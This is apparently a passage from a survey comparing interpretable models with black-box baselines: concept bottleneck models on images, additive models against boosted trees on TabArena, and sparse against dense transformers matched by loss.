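Changing the second model can have a large effect even when the backbone stays the same. With ResNet-18 on CUB-200 and about five concepts per class, the label-free model scored 53.5% and VLG-CBM scored 75.8%. The two also differ in their loss and in how they select and augment the training data, so VLG-CBM's detector may not account for all of the 22-point gap.

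In other designs, the second model is also the backbone. LaBo, for example, applies its head directly to CLIP's similarity scores, and according to *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* it uses up to 10,000 concepts on ImageNet. Comparing it with an ordinary ResNet-50 would again mean comparing models with unequal pretraining.

The same problem affects comparisons among concept models. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) reports 84.4% on CUB-200 for its concept model and lists 74.3% for the label-free model. The concept model's backbone is DINOv2, a vision transformer pretrained without labels, while the label-free model's standard backbone for birds is a ResNet-18. Much of the ten-point lead may therefore come from the backbone.

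### Three baselines for models built on CLIP

Researchers compare these models with three kinds of black box. One is zero-shot CLIP, which picks the class name that best matches the image, without training on the task's labelled images. A concept model with a trained head may beat it simply because the head was trained on those images.

A linear probe is an ordinary linear head on the same frozen features. *Incremental Residual Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) sets it beside post-hoc concept models, and it isolates the effect of the concepts much as KMEx's black box isolates the effect of its prototypes. A fully fine-tuned network also adapts the backbone to the task, and usually scores higher. The gap to a fine-tuned network has two parts:

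concept model − fine-tuned network = (concept model − linear probe) + (linear probe − fine-tuned network).

The second bracket is the effect of freezing the backbone. Interpretability does not require freezing the backbone, since Koh and colleagues trained their backbone. Freezing can account for most of the gap, as it did for the prototype network tested on EuroSAT's satellite images.

Some designs close the gap by adding a path that bypasses the concepts. PCBM-h, a variant of the post-hoc model, adds a second linear head on the backbone's features to correct the concept head's errors. Its accuracy comes from both heads, so a small gap between PCBM-h and the linear probe is weak evidence that the concepts alone predict the class well.

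### Why random words can support high accuracy

Information leakage occurs when concept scores carry information about the class beyond what the concepts mean. A model might score "red wing" at 0.71 for one species and 0.74 for another, and the head could use the difference to tell them apart even if neither species has red wings.

With many concepts, the names may not matter at all. Suppose the backbone produces a list z of d features, and the concept layer multiplies it by a table of weights W with k rows, one per concept. A head with weights v then computes the class score v·(Wz). An ordinary linear probe with weights w computes w·z. The two scores are equal for every image if

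Wᵀv = w.

If W is random and k is at least d, this equation almost certainly has a solution. A head on random "concepts" can therefore reproduce any linear probe exactly. Srivastava and colleagues prove that with fewer concepts, the expected squared error is at most

λ_max (1 − k/d) ‖w‖²,

where λ_max is the largest variance of the features in any direction. The bound falls steadily as k grows and reaches zero at k = d. ResNet-18 has 512 features, so 512 random concepts are enough.

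Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested linear concept models on ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The models scored over 85% even when the concepts were random strings of letters or terms from Roman law. An increase in accuracy as concepts are added is therefore weak evidence that the concepts are useful. In *Concepts from Representations* (2026), for example, accuracy rises with the number of concepts and levels off at about 300, but a random layer would also become more accurate as it grew.

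Tapli and colleagues put a nonlinear step inside the concept layer, so that the layer and the head are no longer equivalent to a single linear classifier. They also train the head to imitate a linear probe on the same encoder, to recover lost accuracy. Even with the nonlinear step, a concept score can still carry extra information about the class.

### Comparing models at an equal number of concepts

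Srivastava and colleagues propose limiting how many concepts each class can use. If the head has a table of weights W with one row for each of C classes, the number of effective concepts is

NEC(W) = (1/C) Σ_i Σ_j 1{W_ij ≠ 0},

where the last term is 1 if class i gives concept j any weight and 0 otherwise. A head with three classes that use four, five and six concepts has an NEC of 5. The researchers compare models at this value because a person can inspect five concepts without much effort. The table gives accuracy in per cent at an NEC of 5. CLIP-RN50 is a version of CLIP with a ResNet-50 image encoder, and the random layer has untrained weights.

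| Dataset and backbone | Random layer | Label-free model | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CLIP-RN50 | 67.6 | 84.1 | 88.6 |
| CIFAR-100, CLIP-RN50 | 29.5 | 56.5 | 65.7 |
| ImageNet, CLIP-RN50 | 18.0 | 52.9 | 59.7 |
| CUB-200, CLIP-RN50 | 25.4 | 31.4 | 60.4 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 41.5 | 60.3 | 73.2 |
| CUB-200, ResNet-18 | 68.9 | 53.5 | 75.8 |

VLG-CBM leads in every row, and the limit usually lowers the random layer's accuracy considerably. The exception is the ResNet-18 on birds, where five random numbers per species give 68.9% accuracy and beat the label-free model by 15 points. That backbone's features probably separate the species so well that almost any combination of them is informative. An NEC of 5 therefore doesn't guarantee that accuracy reflects the named concepts.

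These tables have no black-box row, but the random layer's accuracy is a rough minimum for a black-box model's, because a linear head on a random layer is itself a linear classifier of the backbone's features. On birds with ResNet-18, the random layer averages 73.4% over six NEC values from 5 to 30, so a well-trained linear probe should score at least that. VLG-CBM would then lead such a probe by at most about 2.4 points, and could well score lower. On ImageNet, VLG-CBM's 73.2% is about three points below the 76.1% of torchvision's older ResNet-50.

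Limiting NEC also makes short explanations more complete. Srivastava and colleagues deleted all but the five largest weights for each bird species. This changed 49% of predictions for the label-free model and 81% for LaBo, both without an NEC limit, so a list of their top five concepts would often leave out concepts that change the prediction. The same deletion changed 0.12% of predictions for VLG-CBM at an NEC of 5.

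However, the limit affects some designs more than others. LM4CV, an earlier model, has a dense head, which gives every concept some weight for every class, so it can reach an NEC of 5 only by having five concepts in total. A sparse head can choose a different five for each species from a list of hundreds. With its five concepts, LM4CV scores 3.6% on birds. Srivastava and colleagues treat this as a weakness of dense heads, which is reasonable if the aim is a short explanation. But the score is weak evidence of how good LM4CV's concepts are when it has more of them.

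VLG-CBM has a leak of its own that the limit does not remove. During annotation, Grounding DINO looks only for the attributes listed for the image's true class. If an attribute is listed for only one species, its label can be positive only in images of that species, so the concept layer can learn to detect the species instead of the attribute. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) tested this by replacing every concept name with random text while keeping the lists assigned to the same classes. In its examples, VLG-CBM still made correct predictions with only one or two of the random concepts. Annotating every image for every concept would remove this leak.

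### Black boxes that respond to corrections

Koh and colleagues argued that post-hoc analysis of a black box does not let a user correct its concepts. Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, found a way to do so with a small set of examples that have concept labels. They first train a probe q to predict the concepts from the activations z at one layer of the black box. When a user supplies corrected concepts c′, the method searches for new activations z′ that minimise

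λ × (error of q(z′) in predicting c′) + (distance from z to z′).

The edited activations fit the corrected concepts while staying close to the original activations, and the rest of the network computes a new prediction from them. Laguna and colleagues also fine-tuned the later layers so that corrections would improve predictions more.

They compared these models with a joint bottleneck and a post-hoc bottleneck, and kept the models' parts as similar as possible. The table gives the AUC for the final prediction before any corrections. The animal models used ResNet-18, and the X-ray models predicted whether a radiologist had recorded any finding.

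| Data | Black box | Joint bottleneck | Post-hoc bottleneck | Fine-tuned black box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, complete concepts | 0.686 | 0.713 | 0.707 | 0.695 |
| Animal photographs | 0.996 | 0.988 | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.789 | 0.765 | 0.801 | 0.808 |

The differences on synthetic data are smaller than the variation between runs. On X-rays, the joint bottleneck scores 0.024 below the original black box and 0.043 below the fine-tuned one, so the measured loss in performance from the bottleneck nearly doubles with the stronger baseline. The fine-tuned network had extra training on the small annotated set, but two other ways of fine-tuning on that set gave only 0.773 and 0.785, so the extra data alone is unlikely to explain its lead.

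The bottleneck has an advantage when the concepts contain everything relevant to the prediction and the whole training set has concept labels. On synthetic data of this kind, corrections helped the bottleneck much more than they helped the original black box, although fine-tuning brought the black box to about the same level. When Laguna and colleagues left out some relevant concepts, the original and fine-tuned black boxes both did better than the joint bottleneck, and corrections made the post-hoc bottleneck worse.

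Results on chest X-rays were similar. Corrections did not help the original black box, but they improved the fine-tuned one enough for it to overtake the joint bottleneck. The post-hoc bottleneck started with a higher AUC than the joint one, but corrections improved it only slightly, had no effect or made it worse. Fine-tuning is also practical when concept labels are scarce or the backbone is too large to retrain. One experiment used the image generator Stable Diffusion as the backbone and left out the joint bottleneck because training it would have taken too much computation.

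The activations of a fine-tuned black box can carry information that no concept describes, so the model is still not self-explaining. This may not matter to someone who mainly wants to correct predictions, but seeing everything behind a prediction still requires a bottleneck.

### Whether the gap persists in recent benchmarks

*CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) compared six concept models with an ordinary ResNet-50. All six used the same ResNet-50 backbone and human-annotated concepts. Three are hard, meaning they pass only yes-or-no concepts to the head. The other three are soft and pass richer information, such as probabilities. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

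| Dataset | Black box | Soft models | Hard models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB-200 (birds) | 73 | 70–74 | 72–73 |
| Pascal-Part (objects) | 89 | 80–83 | 52–70 |
| PartImageNet (objects) | 77 | 71–75 | 9–10 |

Alshami and colleagues found almost no accuracy gap on birds, but their black box was weak. Willard and colleagues list 78.7% for an ordinary ResNet-50 on this dataset, and Koh and colleagues' joint bottleneck reached 80.1% with Inception. Alshami and colleagues were studying the concepts rather than trying to maximise accuracy, so their result doesn't show that bottlenecks would match a well-tuned network.

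On PartImageNet, the hard models predict the concepts with 98% accuracy but still fail at the task, because the dataset's 40 concepts cannot distinguish its 158 classes well. Even a classifier given the true concepts gets only about 12% right. The soft models score six times as high, so most of their accuracy must come from information that the yes-or-no concepts do not contain. MCBM is the most accurate concept model on both birds and Pascal-Part, but its concepts are the least accurate (72% on birds, compared with 95% or 96% for the others).

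Hard models classify birds well partly because of how researchers prepare the concept labels. Koh and colleagues gave every photograph of a species the same 112 concept values, chosen by majority vote. Each species has its own combination of values, so a model that recognises the species from any cue can predict all the concept labels correctly, including those for parts not visible in the photograph.

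Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, measured how much of the accuracy the concepts in each photograph can explain. The labels for individual photographs agree with the species-wide labels only 82% of the time. A classifier given the human labels for each photograph identified 37.5% of the birds, while an ordinary concept bottleneck with species-wide labels identified 72.6%. Each photograph had only one annotator, so the labels contain errors, and 37.5% is not a strict limit on the accuracy possible with concepts that correctly describe each photograph.

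They then changed only the backbone of the concept model and measured how accurately a linear classifier could predict species from the concept scores. Accuracy was 72% with ResNet-50, 43% with BagNet-33, 32% with BagNet-17 and 16% with BagNet-9, where the number in each BagNet name is the patch width in pixels. They conclude that most of the class information in ResNet-50's concept scores comes from outside the local patch. But BagNet is also a weaker network. When they trained BagNet-33 jointly on concepts and species, the accuracy from its concept scores was 55%, so the network's own limits could explain at most 17 of the 29 points lost between ResNet-50 and BagNet-33.

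Although BagNet-33 uses small image patches, its concept scores for bodies, wings and tails often depended on the bird's head when the labels were species-wide. The head is a good clue to the species. Labels for individual photographs reduced this dependence on the head.

Benchmarks of models with machine-made concepts differ in what they hold constant. In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) gave LaBo, the label-free model and VLG-CBM the same human-written list of concepts, so the models could differ only in their design and in the second model's labels. They found that those labels can differ considerably from human annotations, and that accurate predictions are a poor guide to concept quality. Tapli and colleagues varied the vision encoder and the model that supplies the concepts, and used a linear probe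 on the same encoder as the baseline.

*AnyBottle* (2026) reports that its concept models match or beat the accuracy of their black-box teachers on six datasets, with far fewer concepts than earlier methods that need no annotations. The teacher for the ISIC-7 skin images was weak, which made it easier to match. The result is evidence that a small bottleneck can preserve a particular teacher's accuracy, though a better-trained network might still be more accurate.

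Accuracy without corrections is also a poor guide to what happens when a user intervenes. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) tests this with a synthetic task about robots, for which the researchers know the right concepts. Correcting uncertain concepts made most models more accurate when the concepts were the right ones or had been discovered from the data. When the concepts were generated automatically, such corrections could make the models less accurate.

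## Tabular data: additive models and boosted trees, with no backbone to share

The columns in a table of patients or loan applicants already have names, so a self-explaining model can work on them directly, whereas a concept bottleneck model has to learn its named concepts from images. Rudin's argument that interpretability need not reduce accuracy relies mostly on tabular data.

### How an additive model reaches a prediction

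A generalised additive model (GAM) learns one function per column and adds up the results. *BAM* (2026), which proposes a variant, gives the general form as

g(y) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + ⋯ + f_m(x_m),

where β₀ is a constant and g puts the prediction on a scale where contributions add up, such as log-odds. Each function is a curve that a person can plot and read. The explainable boosting machine (EBM), developed at Microsoft Research, learns its curves by boosting, which builds a model from many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. Each tree sees only one column, so all the trees for that column add up to one curve.

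An EBM can also include terms for some pairs of columns, and a person can read each of these terms as a heat map. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) sets the number of pairs to 0.9 times the number of columns, so a table with 30 columns would give 30 curves and 27 heat maps.

Suppose an EBM predicts hospital readmission with a constant of −2.0. For one patient, the age curve adds 0.6, the blood pressure curve adds 0.3, and the heat map for the two together adds 0.2. The log-odds are −0.9, a probability of 29%. These terms explain the prediction exactly because the model only adds them up and converts the sum to a probability. They may still misrepresent the medical relationships, since *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020) found that different GAM algorithms gave different insights.

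Boosted-tree models such as XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost use trees that can split on several columns in turn, so their predictions don't reduce to one curve per column. A neural network mixes the columns in its hidden layers, so an additive model fitted to the last hidden layer would have curves for unnamed mixtures of columns, which would explain little. Neither kind of black box therefore has a backbone that an EBM could use and still be readable.

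Boosted trees are still the more natural baseline. Restricting every tree to one column makes a boosted-tree model additive, so an EBM relates to LightGBM roughly as BagNet does to ResNet-50. The restriction should matter most when the outcome depends on combinations of many columns. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) predicts that additive models will lose accuracy on such data, but describes them as competitive with neural networks on tables, particularly small ones.

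### What TabArena holds equal

In *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) compared 16 models, including the EBM, under one protocol. They examined 1,053 datasets and kept 51, rejecting duplicates, tables derived from images and data unsuited to random splits, among others. All models got the same training and test splits, 30 for each small dataset and 9 for each larger one.

On each split, most models run with their default settings and with 200 random configurations. Cross-validation on the training data selects the best configuration. A weighted ensemble of configurations provides another score. The EBM's developers supplied its search space, so a poor search space is unlikely to explain a low score.

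Tuning over 200 configurations takes longer for some models than for others. The median time per thousand rows was 1,332 seconds for the EBM, 417 for LightGBM and 6,565 for RealMLP, a neural network. In the time LightGBM took, the EBM could have tried only about 63 configurations. Erickson and colleagues also let the EBM run past the limit of one hour per configuration, which they say helped its results but affected only a small fraction of trials. *Interpretability-by-Design* matched models on time instead, and stopped one neural additive model after five minutes.

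TabArena lets models add their own preprocessing to a common first step. Requiring identical preprocessing, like requiring a shared training recipe, can put one design at a disadvantage. Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (*Rethinking GA2Ms*, 2026) tested a new additive model on TALENT, a benchmark of 300 tables. They kept TALENT's default encoding, which turns categories into evenly spaced numbers, so that they could compare their results directly with published ones, but they acknowledge that better encodings exist.

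### The gap with and without tuning

TabArena ranks models by Elo, a rating system from chess. If one model's rating is Δ points above another's, its expected share of wins against that model is

1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400)).

The table shows ratings from the first version of the benchmark. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many separately grown trees, has a rating of 1000 with default settings. TabM and TorchMLP are neural networks, and TorchMLP is the simpler one.

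| Model | Default | Tuned | Tuned and ensembled |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealMLP | 1246 | 1349 | 1569 |
| TabM | 1348 | 1455 | 1552 |
| LightGBM | 1206 | 1450 | 1532 |
| CatBoost | 1432 | 1475 | 1489 |
| XGBoost | 1229 | 1409 | 1446 |
| TorchMLP | 1067 | 1223 | 1334 |
| EBM | 1202 | 1236 | 1292 |
| Random forest | 1000 | 1150 | 1201 |
| Linear model | 856 | 882 | 919 |

With default settings, the EBM is level with LightGBM and XGBoost, given uncertainties of about 25 points on each rating, but 230 points behind CatBoost. With tuning and ensembling, LightGBM leads the EBM by 240 points, for an expected win rate of about 80%. Almost all of that lead comes from how much more LightGBM gains from tuning and ensembling:

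1532 − 1292 = (1206 − 1202) + (326 − 90) = 4 + 236 = 240.

As with prototype networks, the ranking can depend on which model is tuned. The tuned and ensembled EBM leads the default LightGBM by 86 points, while the default EBM trails the tuned and ensembled LightGBM by 330. LightGBM probably gains more from tuning because its trees can combine many columns, which gives it more ways to overfit that good settings can prevent.

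Ensembling can also make the EBM harder to read. Taking a weighted average of additive models' log-odds produces another additive model, but averaging their probabilities does not. For example, if two models give probabilities of 90% and 50%, averaging the log-odds gives 75% and averaging the probabilities gives 70%. Even TabArena's default scores come from ensembles of eight models trained on different parts of the data. A hospital that wanted one set of curves might have to use a single EBM, whose accuracy could be slightly lower.

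Elo ratings reflect how often a model beats others, but not by how much. TabArena also reports "improvability", the percentage by which the best method's error on a dataset is lower than a given model's, averaged over datasets. With tuning and ensembling, it is 14.4% for the EBM and 8.3% for LightGBM. On a dataset where the best model has an AUC of 0.900, those percentages would mean AUCs of about 0.883 and 0.891. A gap of 240 Elo points can therefore correspond to a difference of less than 0.01 in AUC.

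With default settings, the EBM and LightGBM have almost the same Elo. The EBM has worse improvability (16.0% compared with 13.3%) but does better on a version of average rank that rewards very high placings on some datasets. Its results seem more uneven, as one would expect if some datasets suit an additive model and others depend on interactions it can't represent.

Later versions of the leaderboard show why the Elo gap is a poor measure of how much performance interpretability sacrifices. Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning*, an undated web page that copies a later leaderboard, puts the EBM about 160 points behind LightGBM and calls this the price of full interpretability. The smaller gap need not mean that the EBM improved, because Elo depends on which methods are compared (*Beyond Foundation Models*, 2026). For instance, CatBoost's tuned and ensembled rating fell from 1489 in 2025 to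 1394 in the September 2026 results reported by *TabPFN-3.5* (2026).

The strongest black boxes on TabArena are now foundation models, networks pretrained on many other tables. In November 2026, *Seldon TFM family* (2026) reported a rating of 1904 for its own model, in fourth place, and 1998 for LimiX-2-1016. *TabAbax* (2026) put the tuned and ensembled LightGBM at about 1411 that month. The EBM trails the leading models by much more than it trails boosted trees, but part of that gap comes from pretraining, which the EBM lacks. Boosted trees are therefore a better baseline for estimating the effect of the additive restriction, though someone choosing a complete system should still consider the foundation models.

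### Why Kruschel and colleagues find no strict trade-off

Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven GAMs with seven other models on 20 tabular datasets. According to Dimitriadis and colleagues, half of the datasets were for binary classification and half for regression. The other models were linear or logistic regression, decision trees, random forests, XGBoost, CatBoost, an ordinary neural network and the more specialised TabNet. Kruschel and colleagues tuned the models using a search with cross-validation, in 68,500 runs. They also examined how readable each model's plots were. They conclude that there is no strict trade-off between predictive performance and interpretability on tabular data.

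TabArena seems to contradict this, but much of the difference comes from the choice of black boxes. After tuning without ensembling, TabArena's EBM is 86 points ahead of the random forest and 13 ahead of TorchMLP, the nearest equivalent to the ordinary neural network. Of the black boxes in both studies, only XGBoost and CatBoost are clearly ahead of the EBM, by 173 and 239 points. Kruschel and colleagues did not test RealMLP or TabM, which do much better than TorchMLP. They also tested seven GAMs, while TabArena has only the EBM and a linear model, so they had more chances to find an additive model that suited a given dataset.

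The tuning budgets differed too. Kruschel and colleagues' 68,500 runs average about 245 per combination of model and dataset, while TabArena's 201 configurations, eight folds and at least nine splits require more than 14,000 fits per combination. These counts are hard to compare because a run may include several fits, and many of TabArena's fits repeat the experiment rather than widen the search. If Kruschel and colleagues did search fewer configurations, that probably favoured the GAMs, since boosted trees gain more from tuning in TabArena.

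Elo can also turn a negligible difference into a loss. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026), the EBM scored 0.8430 on one version of a health-survey task, compared with 0.8439 for CatBoost and 0.8440 for the foundation model TabICL. The three were equivalent under the 0.005 margin the paper had set in advance, but the EBM would lose to both in a ranking by wins. The EBM took 0.1 seconds to make predictions for the 88,413 people in the test set, while TabICL took about 19 minutes on a graphics processor.

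The choice of datasets also matters, because additive models do well on some and poorly on others. In TabArena, the tuned and ensembled EBM had the lowest error of all 44 entries on one of the 51 datasets. This is consistent with the conclusion that there is no *strict* trade-off, which requires only that interpretable models sometimes match black boxes. However, TabArena's average supports expecting somewhat higher error from an EBM than from a well-tuned boosted-tree model when the dataset isn't known in advance.

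A more flexible additive model may narrow that gap. The model by Dimitriadis and colleagues ranks in the top third of about 30 methods on TALENT. But it includes a term for every pair of columns, so a table with 30 columns needs 435 pair terms, far more than anyone is likely to read. Versions without these terms did worse on every dataset tested.

Dimitriadis and colleagues also removed a connected region from the training data of 40 regression tasks and tested the models on that region. Their model's performance fell less than LightGBM's. Random splits, like those in TabArena, can't measure this advantage, so using an additive model may sacrifice less performance when new cases differ from the training data.

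### Testing post-hoc methods against known contributions

Researchers can check a post-hoc method by applying it to an additive model, such as an EBM, and comparing the result with the contributions they read directly from the model. SHAP estimates Shapley values for a model's inputs, and LIME fits a linear model to the black box's outputs near one input. Either should recover those contributions. This is the same control as running integrated gradients on a B-cos network.

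Carmichael and Scheirer (2021), in *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers*, ran such tests on thousands of synthetic formulas and on GAMs and sparse neural networks trained on real data. These models could include terms that depend on several columns, which complicates the comparison. For example, a lending model might have one term for age, worth 0.4 for some applicant, and one joint term for income and debt, worth 1.0. A post-hoc method might give age 0.4, income 0.7 and debt 0.3, but the model has no separate contribution for income to compare with the 0.7.

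Carmichael and Scheirer therefore group terms that share columns and compare the totals. Here the method's totals are correct for both groups (0.4 and 1.0), but comparing totals can't show whether it divided the 1.0 correctly between income and debt. A second score measures how closely the terms match by dividing the number of columns two terms share by the number that appear in either. The age terms match perfectly, for a score of 1. Income and debt each cover half of the joint term, so their group scores 1/2. The average over the two groups is 0.75.

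SHAP did best of the five methods tested, but all five began to fail as the number of columns grew and as the models included more interactions or more complex ones. Some explanations added up to roughly the right prediction but gave individual columns the wrong importance.

There are several reasons why a good result on an additive model might not carry over to a black box. If a model has no interactions and SHAP fills in missing columns independently of the others, the exact Shapley value of column i is

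φ_i = f_i(x_i) − average of f_i.

This is the model's own contribution, measured from its average. That makes SHAP's target correct by construction, so the test measures only how well SHAP estimates it. The methods got worse as interactions increased, and a boosted-tree model may combine many columns.

A network that mixes all its columns may also have no separate contributions to recover. The grouping test would put all its columns in one group, and any explanation that added up to the prediction would get a perfect total. The second score would be only 1/d for d columns, which would reveal the problem. Carmichael and Scheirer acknowledge that their test would mean little for most deep networks. Failure on an additive model is more informative than success, since there is little reason to trust a method on a harder case if it gets a simple, known one wrong.

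### SENN, ExpO and the missing exchange rate

A self-explaining neural network, or SENN, is less restricted than a GAM. In its simplest form, it computes

f(x) = θ₁(x) x₁ + ⋯ + θ_m(x) x_m,

where a network calculates new coefficients θ for every input. Because each coefficient can depend on all the columns, a person can't plot one curve per column that holds for everyone. Training penalises coefficients that change quickly between similar inputs, so that each explanation holds at least nearby.

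Plumb, Perer and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*, propose keeping an ordinary network and training it to be easier to explain afterwards. Their method, ExpO, samples points x′ near each training input, fits a linear explanation g to the network's outputs there, and adds the average squared error

(g(x′) − f(x′))²

to the training loss, multiplied by a chosen weight. The architecture can stay the same, so measuring the effect on accuracy is simple. On a hospital mortality task, accuracy was 83.0% without the penalty and 83.4% with it, and the errors of the post-hoc explanations fell by about half or more.

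The comparison with SENN on a breast cancer dataset has no such control because SENN needs its own structure. Plumb and colleagues explained both models with LIME and with MAPLE, which uses a random forest to determine which training examples are nearby. The table gives the mean squared error of the explanations around each input, so lower is better.

| Model | Accuracy | LIME error | MAPLE error |
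|---|---|---|---|
| ExpO, tuned for accuracy | Highest | 0.1 | 0.039 |
| SENN | Much lower | 0.013 | 0.014 |
| ExpO, stronger penalty | About the same as SENN | 0.0035 | 0.0014 |

SENN was less accurate than the first ExpO model but easier to explain, although the difference in MAPLE error is about as large as its standard error. Plumb and colleagues write that these results alone give "no objective way to decide" which model is better. They still lean towards ExpO because they read its MAPLE error of 0.039 as about 4% of probability, which they consider acceptable for a model that makes far fewer mistakes. However, they define MAPLE error as a squared error. The square root of 0.039 is about 0.20, so the explanation is typically off by about 20 percentage points, which is much harder to accept. The corresponding figure for SENN is 12 points.

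To choose between SENN and ExpO, a user would have to decide how much accuracy to trade for a given reduction in explanation error. Someone willing to give up half a point of accuracy for each point of reduction would accept up to four points less accuracy for SENN's eight-point advantage. Someone who cares only about predictions would choose ExpO. Participants in *HIVE* gave different rates depending on the stakes, so no single rate would suit every application. Choosing between an EBM and LightGBM also requires such a rate, which should be in units such as AUC or the cost of errors because an Elo gap can change when other models join the leaderboard.

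There is no need to weigh accuracy against interpretability if one model is at least as good on both and better on one. Plumb and colleagues looked for such a case by strengthening ExpO's penalty until its accuracy was about the same as SENN's. The new ExpO model had lower explanation errors than SENN with both LIME and MAPLE, and they concluded that it was more interpretable.

But SENN produces its own explanations, so a user would not need LIME. Plumb and colleagues report that SENN's explanations have an error of 0.000031, over a hundred times lower than LIME's on the strongly penalised ExpO model. On their measure of how much explanations change between similar inputs, where lower is better, SENN scores 0.0021 and that ExpO model 0.000024. SENN is thus far better on the first measure and far worse on the second, though they call the results generally comparable. Even at equal predictive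 accuracy, choosing between the models requires deciding how much the accuracy of explanations matters relative to their stability.

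## Language models: sparse and dense transformers matched by loss

Plumb and colleagues strengthened ExpO's penalty until its accuracy matched SENN's, then asked which model was easier to explain. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) make the same kind of comparison between language models in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, matching the models on pretraining loss. A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). Its loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next, so a lower loss means better predictions.

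### How weight-sparse training works

In an ordinary, or dense, transformer, almost every weight is nonzero, so each neuron can read from and write to every channel of the residual stream, the list of numbers that passes from layer to layer. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers in which most weights are exactly zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

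Training starts with a dense network. After each step, the procedure keeps the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. The number of weights kept falls steadily over the first half of training. The procedure also sets about three-quarters of the activations to zero. The models usually have eight layers and are trained on Python code generated by other language models.

A weight-sparse transformer only partly fits the definition of a self-explaining model. Its few nonzero weights define the whole computation, but people interpret that computation by studying circuits, which a separate method extracts after training.

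### Finding the smallest circuit for a task

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two ways to continue a piece of Python code. In one, it has to close a string with the same type of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. In another, it has to track whether a variable holds a set or a string.

A circuit consists of nodes and edges. A node is a single neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to one residual channel. An edge is a nonzero weight that connects two nodes. To find the circuit for a task, the pruning method learns which nodes to keep by minimising

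task loss + c × (number of nodes kept),

where c sets how strongly the method favours small circuits. It freezes every deleted node at its average activation over the pretraining data. The standard target is a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the correct answer.

Gao and colleagues applied this method to a sparse and a dense model with comparable pretraining loss. They tuned the pruning separately for each combination of model and task, with 256 trials each, so neither model was pruned with settings chosen for the other. Averaged over the tasks, the sparse model's circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges as the dense model's at every target task loss.

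### What other matching rules would show

Matching models by loss does not account for differences in compute. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of comparable capability, both to train and to run. Part of the reason is that an H100 graphics processor performs about 989 trillion operations a second on dense blocks of numbers, but only about 60 trillion on the circuitry that can skip scattered zeros. Leo Gao writes in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that the method "comes at a terrible cost", which he accepts because it makes the circuits so clean.

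The table shows how the comparison would probably change under other rules.

| Held equal | Lower pretraining loss | Smaller circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | Equal | Sparse, about 16-fold |
| Total parameters, including zeros | Dense | Sparse |
| Nonzero parameters | Probably sparse | Probably sparse |
| Training compute | Dense, by a wide margin | Not measured |

The second row follows from an experiment in which Gao and colleagues fixed the total number of parameters and set more of them to zero. Loss got worse and circuits got smaller. In another experiment, they fixed the number of nonzero parameters and made the network larger, which lowered the loss and made circuits smaller. They compared sparse models only with one another, so the third row, which extends the result to a fully dense model, is an extrapolation.

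With equal compute, the dense model could be far larger or train for much longer, and would predict text better. Its circuits might then grow or shrink. For the sparse models, longer training lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger. A sparse model with a hundredth of its usual compute might fail some tasks, leaving no circuits to measure for them.

Matching on loss suits a scientist studying how a model of a given ability works. A company deciding what to train would want a comparison at equal compute, where the sparse model's disadvantage is so large that smaller circuits would rarely outweigh it.

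*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) reports results under two matching rules side by side. Its five-layer model, trained on children's stories, restricts activations instead of weights. Each layer's feedforward block has 8,192 neurons, but only eight can be active for any token. To score a neuron, GPT-4o-mini describes the text that activates it most, then uses the description to predict whether the neuron is active on new examples, where guessing scores 0.5. All the models were trained on the same text in the same order.

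| Model | Neurons per layer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, matched on loss | 1,024 | 0.605 |
| Dense, matched on width | 8,192 | 0.667 |
| Activation-sparse | 8,192 | 0.866 |

The sparse model's lead over the loss-matched baseline has two parts:

0.866 − 0.605 = (0.667 − 0.605) + (0.866 − 0.667) = 0.062 + 0.199.

Sparsity accounts for about three-quarters of the lead and width for the rest, although the two dense scores have overlapping confidence intervals. The sparse model leads with either baseline, but the size of its lead depends on which one is used. The table also shows that the sparse model needs eight times as many neurons per layer to reach the same loss.

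### Whether circuit size favours the sparse model

Training limits the number of nonzero weights in the sparse model, and circuit size is the number of nonzero weights, or edges, in a circuit. Suppose a circuit in each model has ten residual channels feeding ten neurons. In the dense model, every channel connects to every neuron, so the circuit has 100 edges. If each neuron in the sparse model has only four inputs, its circuit has at most 40. The sparse circuit is then at least 2.5 times smaller, even though both circuits have the same number of nodes.

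The pruning method widens this gap because it deletes nodes but not individual edges. A dense circuit's edge count therefore includes every weight between its remaining nodes, even those too small to matter. Gao and colleagues say pruning edges directly would be better. This would probably reduce the 16-fold difference, though nobody has measured by how much.

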